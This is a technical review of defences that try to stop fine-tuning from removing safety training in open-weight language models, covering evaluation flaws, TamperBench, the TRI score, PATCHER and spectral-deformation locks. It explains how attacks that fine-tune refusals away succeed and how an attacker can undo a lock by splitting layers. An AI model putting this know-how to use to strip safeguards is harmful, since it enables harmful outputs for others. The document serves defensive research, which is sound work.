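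The attack also did nothing to preserve the models' capability, since it trained them only on harmful answers. In the introduction to *One Step to the Side*, Zloczower and colleagues describe an attacker who adds ordinary examples to keep the model useful. They claim that this breaks every defence they tested, but the results section gives no figures for it. If the claim is right, the runs in which capability collapsed make the defences look better than they are.

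### Why limited assumptions don't guarantee failure

Zloczower and colleagues explain their results by arguing that each template protects a model only against a limited attacker. The protection covers a small region around the released weights or a short simulated attack, and continued training moves the model beyond it. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the templates alone. TAR, for instance, resisted many attacks that were far longer than the ones it simulated.

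An invented example shows what the argument leaves open. Let *s* measure how far a model has moved towards harmful behaviour, from 0 at release to 1 at full compliance. Suppose that each training step adds *g* + *cs*, where *g* is the progress possible at release and *cs* is the extra progress that becomes possible as the model moves. After *n* steps,

$$s_n = \frac{g}{c}\left[(1+c)^n - 1\right]$$

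With *g* and *c* both at 0.01, the model reaches full compliance after 70 steps. A defence that makes *g* a hundred times smaller, much as Booster tries to shrink the harmful gradient, delays this to step 464. After 100 steps, the defended model has moved only 0.017, so a test that short would make the defence look almost perfect.

Suppose *c* is zero, so progress never gets easier. The undefended model then takes 100 steps and the defended one 10,000, about three times the length of the experiment. The defence changed *g* by the same factor in both cases, but it added either a few hundred steps or nearly 10,000, depending on what lies outside the region it was trained to protect. Only an experiment can determine which case applies, and the result may differ between models, as it did for VAA.

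The example assumes plain gradient descent. Zloczower and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales gradients, so shrinking them all by the same factor would hardly slow the attack. That might be one reason the delays were short. They don't report how far the weights had moved when harmfulness began to rise, which would have tested the explanation more directly.

Some of the defences also faced a harder attack than they were designed for. *Vaccine* and *Booster* both address fine-tuning services, where a customer uploads some harmful data and the provider runs the training. The provider can limit the number of steps and mix in safe examples, but not once an attacker has the weights. Failure in this experiment therefore doesn't show that the two methods are useless to a provider.

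Each of the 72 runs used a single random seed, and all of them saw the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues found that data order alone could decide whether an attack on TAR succeeded. Using only one order casts more doubt on the exception, VAA on Zephyr, than on the main result. One order that makes a model harmful is enough to show that its defence can fail. VAA on Zephyr withstood the one order tested at each learning rate, but it might not withstand another.

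The learning rates raise a similar doubt. If O'Neill and colleagues' figures apply here, the highest rate tested was a tenth of the best rate for LoRA, and the lowest was a hundredth. That would mean the defences that failed did so under fairly gentle training, and the one that held might fail at a higher rate.

The experiment provides no evidence about template 2 and is not a fair test of every original method. Fan and colleagues designed their method to remove knowledge about biological weapons. Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to protect refusals. They also chose the settings of four defences partly by their scores on the same 600 questions they later used to measure capability.

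Early points on the cost curves need particular caution because 15 of the 21 checkpoints fall within the warm-up. By the last of these, step 331, the model had received the equivalent of about 162 steps at the peak learning rate. This period also takes up most of the curves' width because the scale is logarithmic. A long flat stretch at the left of a curve may therefore reflect the attack's slow start rather than a strong defence, though comparison with the undefended model helps to tell the two apart.

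### An independent check with tuned attacks

Defences usually prove less resistant in independent tests than their original papers report. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of attack steps, but the best result in independent tests is several hundred.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compares defences against a strong version of each attack. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without reducing its score on a general-knowledge test by more than 10%. This follows the same reasoning as *B*(*T*), except that they searched over settings rather than the length of a single run.

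They built seven defences themselves, including Booster and SDD, and applied them to three models with about eight billion weights. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the average harmfulness of models with Booster or SDD ended within 0.04 of the undefended model's. This supports the finding that the two defences offer little protection. Because the search covered several kinds of attack, this support does not depend on one data order or three learning rates.

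Hossain and colleagues also tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. At a batch size of eight, that would be about ten harmful examples in total. When they tuned Booster's settings against this attack, harmfulness afterwards fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 whatever the settings.

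The weak attack on Booster was shorter, at 64 steps, and also had far less harmful data in each batch, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in results came from the number of steps. Testing Booster against 64 steps of entirely harmful data, or several thousand steps with 2% harmful data, would help to separate the two effects.

### Doubling the length of an attack

Researchers who study image classifiers have faced the same problem. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing whether slightly altered inputs can fool a model, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues discuss attacks that improve the alteration over many iterations. They recommend plotting the attack's success against the number of iterations until the curve levels off, then doubling the number to check that success doesn't rise further. They add that hardly any realistic attacker could run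 100 iterations but not 1,000.

The advice has to be adapted for fine-tuning. An attack on an image classifier normally has to keep its change to the image below a fixed size, so extra iterations only find a better change within that limit. Fine-tuning has no such limit, so extra steps can move the model further from its released weights, teach it new material or break it. A harmfulness score that stops rising may therefore mean that the attack has reached its full strength, or that the model is broken.

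The next table uses invented numbers and a minimum capability of 0.54.

| Steps | Harmfulness | Capability | Most harmful usable checkpoint so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 4,000 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The last column shows that the attacker's best usable result stops improving after 1,000 steps. Testing only to 500 steps would miss the defence's failure at 1,000. Comparing only the final scores at 2,000 and 4,000 steps could wrongly suggest that the defence gets stronger, because harmfulness falls between them.

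Testing the effect of doubling an attack's length also requires a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule, not just a comparison between the middle and end of one run. In the experiment by Zloczower and colleagues, the number of steps more than doubles between the checkpoint at step 1,557 and the last one at 3,375. But if the cosine schedule fell to zero, as it usually does, the training up to those checkpoints was equivalent to about 1,240 and 1,690 steps at the peak learning rate, an increase of only 36%. The last 1,083 steps would have contributed about 6% of the total. The measured damage will therefore tend to level off near the end of such a run, even if a longer attack would do more.

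Zloczower and colleagues did not run an attack twice as long, and they acknowledge that three epochs is a limited budget. This matters little for most of their models, because the defences had already failed. A run of 6,750 steps with a new schedule, several data orders and a higher learning rate would be most useful for VAA on Zephyr. More distinct examples could also matter, because every step after the first epoch repeated data the model had already seen.

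*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards against harmful fine-tuning remained brittle when users manipulated only the prompts or internal activations. Such tampering needs no training, so the number of training steps a defence withstands doesn't measure its resistance to it.

### Scoring the whole run

Two defences can reach the same final score after failing at very different times. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, argue that a model which stays safe for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. They propose a score that covers the whole attack:

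$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t) \cdot \text{Capability}(t)\, dt$$

TRI stands for tamper resistance integral. Safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The published TRI scores are presumably averages over the run, because they lie between 0.145 and 0.358, while the integral over 500 steps could be as high as 500.

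Suppose that a model has a constant capability of 0.6. Its safety is 0.75 at first, which corresponds to guessing on four-option questions, and drops to 0.35 when the safeguard fails. Over a run of 500 steps, the average score is

$$0.6\left(0.35 + 0.40 \times \frac{\text{step of failure}}{500}\right)$$

A defence that fails at step 50 gets 0.234, and one that fails at step 400 gets 0.402. A test at the end of the run would give 0.21 for both.

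Dahlgren and Muhamed tested models only every 100 steps, so a defence that fails at step 10 gets the same score as one that fails at step 90. Some attacks on refusals succeed within ten steps. The experiment by Zloczower and colleagues is better suited to finding such failures because its early checkpoints are closely spaced, despite its slow warm-up.

The TRI also doesn't measure the attacker's success, because it multiplies safety by capability. A safe model that has lost most of its abilities (0.8 × 0.3) gets the same score as an unsafe one that has kept them (0.3 × 0.8), but only the second would be much use to an attacker. A self-destructive defence that works as intended would get a low score because it destroys the model's capability.

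TAR came last among the eleven models that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested, with a TRI of 0.145 in their table and 0.161 in their text. Its average safety was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The model was probably failing to give valid answers at all, which would also explain why its average capability was only 0.144.

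Small differences in TRI mean little. A version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist disturbances of its internal activations scored 0.321, which Dahlgren and Muhamed describe as better than the undefended Llama 3.1 8B's 0.316. But changing the batch size from eight to four moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times that difference. The undefended model was also a later version of Llama, so the comparison doesn't isolate the defence. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini had the highest score, 0.358, with no special defence against tampering. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its training on high-quality synthetic text may have left it with less hazardous knowledge to recover. If so, its score reflects what the model knew at the start more than how many steps a safeguard lasted.

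## Training a defence against longer simulated attacks

Booster prepares a model for one step of harmful fine-tuning, TAR for 64, and a newer defence called PATCHER for 300. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER and argues that earlier defences simulated attacks that were too short to protect a model against full fine-tuning. Long simulations take a lot of compute, so PATCHER uses each one many times.

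### One simulated attack for 1,000 updates

PATCHER needs one set of harmful requests with safe answers and another with harmful answers. Each round starts with a simulated attack, in which the training program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on the harmful answers for 300 steps. It then subtracts the original weights from the copy's fine-tuned weights to get the attack vector, which is the total change in each weight.

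Next, the program trains the original model on the safe answers. It minimises

$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \alpha\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, δ for the attack vector and *L*<sub>safe</sub> for the ordinary loss on the safe answers. The first term is low if the model would still give safe answers after the attack, and the second is low if it gives them now. PATCHER's developers set α to 0.5, so the two count equally. After 1,000 updates with the same δ, the program attacks the improved model to get a new vector. It repeats the whole cycle 15 times.

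A full run therefore takes 15,000 defence updates and 4,500 attack steps. Running a fresh 300-step attack for every update would take 4.5 million attack steps. The developers measured 2.25 hours for PATCHER and one hour for ordinary safety training. If all steps take about equally long, the simulated attacks account for only 0.3 hours of the difference. Most of the rest probably comes from calculating the loss at two sets of weights in every update. A second version runs the attack and the defence at the same time on separate processors, which cuts the time to 1.55 hours but doubles memory use.

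Reusing the vector is an approximation, because the same attack would move the model's weights by a different amount as those weights change. TAR ignores this effect within a single update, and PATCHER ignores it for 1,000 updates in a row.

### How much a longer simulation should help

The defender wants to change the released weights so that the model stays safe after a real attack of *T*<sub>test</sub> steps. The exact gradient would have to account for how each change affects every step of that attack. PATCHER instead uses the gradient of the safe loss at the weights that a simulated attack reaches after *T*<sub>train</sub> steps. The relative error σ is the length of the difference between the two gradients, divided by the length of the exact one. If σ is below 1, a small enough update using the approximate gradient still makes the attacked model safer.

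Proposition 1 in the paper limits this error when the simulation is no longer than the real attack. For a small learning rate, the limit is approximately

$$\sigma \le \eta\,\big(M_-\,T_{\text{test}} + M_+\,G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big)$$

Here η is the learning rate. *M*<sub>−</sub> is the most the gradient of the harmful loss can change per unit of movement in the weights, and *M*<sub>+</sub> is the same limit for the safe loss. *G* is the largest ratio of the harmful gradient to the safe gradient over the part of the real attack the simulation leaves out.

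The table uses η = 0.00001, as in PATCHER's training, and a real attack of 2,000 steps. The other values are invented, with *M*<sub>−</sub> = *M*<sub>+</sub> = 10 and *G* = 1. The last column uses the exact formula from the proof, (1 − η*M*<sub>−</sub>)<sup>−*T*<sub>test</sub></sup> (1 − η*M*<sub>+</sub>*G*)<sup>*T*<sub>train</sub> − *T*<sub>test</sub></sup> − 1.

| Simulated steps | Approximate limit on the error | Exact limit |
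|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| 300 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

An error of up to 0.20 remains even when the simulation is as long as the attack. It comes from the first term, η*M*<sub>−</sub>*T*<sub>test</sub>, because the defender still treats the attack vector as fixed. This term grows with the length of the real attack, so a developer can't remove it by simulating more steps. Once the exact limit passes 1, the proposition no longer guarantees that an update helps. With these numbers, that happens when the real attack reaches about 3,600 steps for a 300-step simulation, or about 6,900 steps if the simulation is always as long as the attack.

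The proposition assumes that the attacker uses plain gradient descent with the same data and learning rate as the simulation, but PATCHER's experiments used AdamW and different data. *G* may also rise as the defence succeeds, because PATCHER lowers the safe loss at the attacked weights. This tends to shrink the safe gradient there, making the harmful gradient relatively larger. Even if the gradient for each update is accurate, the finished model may not withstand an attack.

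When PATCHER's developers varied the length of the simulated attack, 50 steps gave little protection. Resistance improved quickly up to 300 steps and then levelled off. The developers see the early improvement as support for the proposition, but the formula would predict more change after 300 steps than before. In the example above, the approximate limit falls by only 0.025 between 50 and 300 steps, then by 0.17 between 300 and 2,000. The developers suggest that longer simulations stopped helping because the simulated and real attacks used different data and diverged.

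By a second proposition, using one vector for *k* updates adds only about η²*M*<sub>−</sub>*M*<sub>+</sub>*Tk* to the limit, where *T* is the length of both the simulated and the real attack. In the example, with *T* = 2,000 and *k* = 1,000, this is 0.02. Reuse had a larger effect in practice. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 8.8% when each vector was used for 200 updates, 11.0% for 500 and 18.2% for 1,000. The main results use 1,000, which takes the least computation of the three settings but is also the least resistant to attack. If the total number of updates stayed at 15,000, using each vector for only 200 also meant training against 75 different attacks instead of 15, which could explain part of the improvement.

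### Results after 2,000 steps

Most of the PATCHER experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. The researchers started from the base version and taught it to follow instructions before applying any defence. For comparison, they trained other copies with Vaccine, Booster and TAR, and one with ordinary safety training on the same safe answers.

The standard attack was full fine-tuning for 2,000 steps with a batch size of four. It used 200 harmful examples and 800 school maths questions, so the model saw each example about eight times. An answer counted as a success only if another model, Qwen3-Max, gave it the highest of five grades for harmfulness. Success rates are averages over five runs on 250 requests from AdvBench.

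| Source of the harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0% | 72.6% | 57.4% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 78.5% | 68.2% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 84.5% | 77.7% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

PATCHER's simulated attacks used a separate part of BeaverTails, which probably explains why it did best against attacks with that dataset. Against attacks with Toxic-DPO, it hardly helped on AdvBench but did better on two other sets of requests. On one of them, the attack's success rate was 57.3%, compared with 71.1% after ordinary safety training. The results for TAR are weak evidence about the original method, because the researchers ran 250 rounds of it instead of 750 to keep the training budgets similar.

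Larger models were less well protected. After the BeaverTails attack, the AdvBench success rate was 33.1% for Qwen3-4B with PATCHER and 56.2% with ordinary safety training. For Llama-3-8B, the two rates were 56.4% and 90.7%.

The size of PATCHER's advantage also depends heavily on the judge. The researchers graded the BeaverTails results again with four other models.

| Judge | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER | Reduction |
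|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 56.0% | 18.2% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.2% | 20.5% | 30% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 31.1% | 21.9% | 30% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 19.5% | 14.0% | 28% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.7% | 15.7% | 28% |

The researchers point out that PATCHER did best under every judge, but four of the five judges found less than half the reduction reported in the main results. It isn't clear whether the main results or those four judges are closer to the truth. A student who labelled 200 of the AdvBench answers by hand classed 51 as harmful. Qwen3-Max classed 54 as harmful, including 42 of the student's 51. That supports Qwen3-Max's overall count, but the paper doesn't break the labels down by defence.

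### The attacker chooses the length second

A 2,000-step attack is nearly seven times as long as the 300-step attack that PATCHER simulates, but it uses only a third more harmful examples. Every example in the simulated attack is harmful, so 300 steps with a batch size of four use 1,200 harmful examples. Only a fifth of the examples in the real attack are harmful, so 2,000 steps use 1,600. The main result is therefore weak evidence that PATCHER can withstand attacks much longer than those it simulates.

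The researchers also varied the length of the real attack. Averaged over all lengths, the success rate on AdvBench was 51.4% lower with PATCHER than with ordinary safety training. The reduction in the standard attack was 67.5%, so PATCHER must have helped less at some other lengths. Its lead over the other defences stayed fairly constant as the number of steps grew, but these runs kept the dataset size fixed, so the longer ones mostly repeated the same examples. PATCHER's protection weakened in a separate experiment with larger datasets, and an attacker could use more data and more steps together. The researchers suggest that more varied data leads the attack along paths that the simulations didn't cover.

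Because the attacker chooses the length of an attack after the model's release, Zloczower and colleagues conclude that a durable defence "cannot rely on out-training the attacker" and must work against attacks longer than those used to build and test it. Their survey doesn't include PATCHER, which would belong with the other defences that simulate an attack.

Lengthening an attack also takes less compute than extending the defence to match it. Suppose that a developer simulates 5,000 steps in each of 15 rounds. An attacker can respond by training for 10,000 steps, which is 5,000 more. To match that, the developer would need to run 75,000 more simulated steps before release. Casper and colleagues note that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

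By this argument, a defence cannot succeed only by simulating longer attacks, but resistance can still carry over to attacks outside the simulations, as it sometimes did with TAR. PATCHER's training also offers some evidence of this. The researchers drew new harmful examples for each simulated attack, yet the safe loss rose more slowly in later rounds, so what the model learned from earlier attack vectors carried over to new ones.

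PATCHER's developers also tested several attacks that changed something other than length, keeping the total at 2,000 steps. With a higher learning rate, the attack's average success rate against PATCHER over three sets of requests was 64.4%, compared with about 21% for the standard attack. Against ordinary safety training, the higher-rate attack averaged 79.9%. In Proposition 1, attack length always appears multiplied by the learning rate, so this result may hint at what a longer attack would do. But the same product of steps and learning rate has had very different effects in other experiments.

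Another attack used a loss that makes harmful answers more likely and refusals less likely. PATCHER did about as well against it as ordinary safety training. The attack's average success rates were 44.6% against PATCHER and 46.8% against ordinary safety training in one version, and 42.1% and 40.7% in another. The probability of safe answers dropped sharply after about 500 steps. The researchers conclude that this loss moves the weights in different directions than the simulated attacks do.

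LoRA attacks gave the widest range of results. At a low learning rate, 2,000 steps produced an average success rate of 0.7% against PATCHER. The same attack reached only 1.3% after ordinary safety training, so it was too weak to test a defence. At a higher learning rate, the same number of steps produced success rates of 61.0% against PATCHER and 67.5% after ordinary safety training. The researchers propose simulating attackers with a wider variety of learning rates, optimizers and losses.

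All these results come from PATCHER's developers. An independent test with several thousand steps of entirely harmful data and many distinct examples would give better evidence of how well PATCHER resists long attacks, particularly if the testers also tuned the learning rate.

### Making a model hard to train at all

PATCHER tries to keep a model safe after an attack has changed its weights. Another approach tries to prevent training from making progress, whatever data the attacker uses. In *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (2025), Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues proposed a lock that makes training too slow and unstable to succeed on any task. They compared it to digital rights management (the technical locks on films and music) and to the laws against breaking those locks.

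The lock exploits the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. An invented loss with two weights illustrates the effect:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(c\,x^2 + y^2)$$

Each step of gradient descent multiplies *x* by 1 − η*c* and *y* by 1 − η. If η*c* is greater than 2, *x* grows with every step and training breaks down. With *c* = 10, a learning rate of 0.1 is safe and halves *y* in about seven steps. With *c* = 1,000,000, a safe rate of 0.000001 takes about 693,000 steps to halve *y*. The high curvature in *x* forces the attacker to take tiny steps in *y* as well.

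Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, use two standard results to connect curvature with training length. For ordinary gradient descent and for Nesterov's method, a faster variant, the numbers of steps are

$$k_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{(\Lambda D)^2}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad k_{\text{Nesterov}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\Lambda D^2}{\varepsilon}} - 1$$

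Λ is the largest curvature and *D* is the distance from the released weights to the attacker's solution. In the first formula, ε is the size the gradient has to fall to, and in the second it is the excess loss the attacker will accept. Making Λ 100 times larger multiplies the result of the first formula by 10,000, but that of the second by only about 10.

Both formulas give a number of steps that is always enough, but a particular attack may need far fewer. The second also requires a convex loss, which has a single valley, and a language model's loss generally isn't convex. The original contribution is a proof that a developer can raise the maximum curvature by enlarging certain values in the weight matrices, provided that neighbouring parts of the network line up suitably. The proof guarantees high curvature, but not that every attack will take a given number of steps.

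In the version they tested, Rosati and colleagues chose five layers at random and multiplied the 25 largest singular values of each by a factor α. Singular values describe how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. After each of these layers they inserted another that undoes the added stretching, so the model's answers stay almost the same. Even when α was a billion, scores on four general benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point.

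They applied the lock to a Llama-3.1-8B model that had undergone unlearning. Without the lock, fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.00001 raised the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio above 60% in about 26 steps. With α at 10,000, the model's perplexity doubled within about 13 steps on average at all five learning rates they tried. They defined this as a breakdown and counted it as a success for the defence. In these experiments, the lock mostly worked by ruining the model during training, which leaves the attacker free to start again, as with TAR.

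A lock that is too weak can help the attacker. At the lowest learning rate, harmful fine-tuning took 293 steps to reach the target score on the unlocked model but only 33 on the model locked with α at 1,000, although at least one of the three runs also damaged the model. The same thing happened when gpt-oss-20b was fine-tuned with LoRA. At one learning rate, an α of 1,000 shortened the attack from 580 steps to 16, while every run broke down with an α of 10,000. As in Rosati and colleagues' rescaling of the *Deep Ignorance* models, larger gradients speed up learning as long as training remains stable.

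For comparison, the researchers attacked models protected by ten earlier defences, and none withstood the attacks once they varied the learning rate. At the lowest rate, for example, a model defended with TAR still had only 31% accuracy on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps. At the highest rate, which was 30 times as large, its accuracy passed 60% after about 66 steps.

### How an attacker can undo the lock

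Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who understands the lock can restore fast training by adding layers to the model. Replacing each layer with *k* layers reduces the largest singular value from *M* to the *k*-th root of *M*. If *M* is one million, using three layers for each original one reduces the value to 100. If the developer makes the lock a thousand times stronger, the attacker needs only five layers instead of three to bring the value below 100.

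They tested this on a small chat model with 360 million weights, whose refusals fine-tuning could normally remove within ten steps. They locked all its layers and then undid the lock. At the strongest setting they report, this made the model about ten times larger and raised the time for each training step from 2.7 seconds to 7.5. The remaining burden on the attacker is therefore extra memory and time per step, which a count of steps doesn't measure. They also acknowledge that the lock is not hidden and that an attacker could reverse it more directly.

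They argue that the same limit applies to any defence that works by making harmful training take longer. PATCHER doesn't clearly fall into this group. It changes what the model has learned so that safe answers remain likely after an attack, whereas the proof concerns changes that leave the model's answers the same.

Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend such locks for preventing accidents, such as a user unintentionally removing a model's refusals, and not for stopping determined attackers. Even for preventing accidents, the locks have a serious drawback because they also block harmless fine-tuning, and many people download open models to adapt them.

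In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues try to make a model hard to fine-tune on harmful tasks while keeping it useful for other tasks. They do this by controlling the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Their theory covers only linear models, though they also ran experiments on deep networks. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple address the related problem of letting people run a model without letting them adapt it to unauthorised uses.
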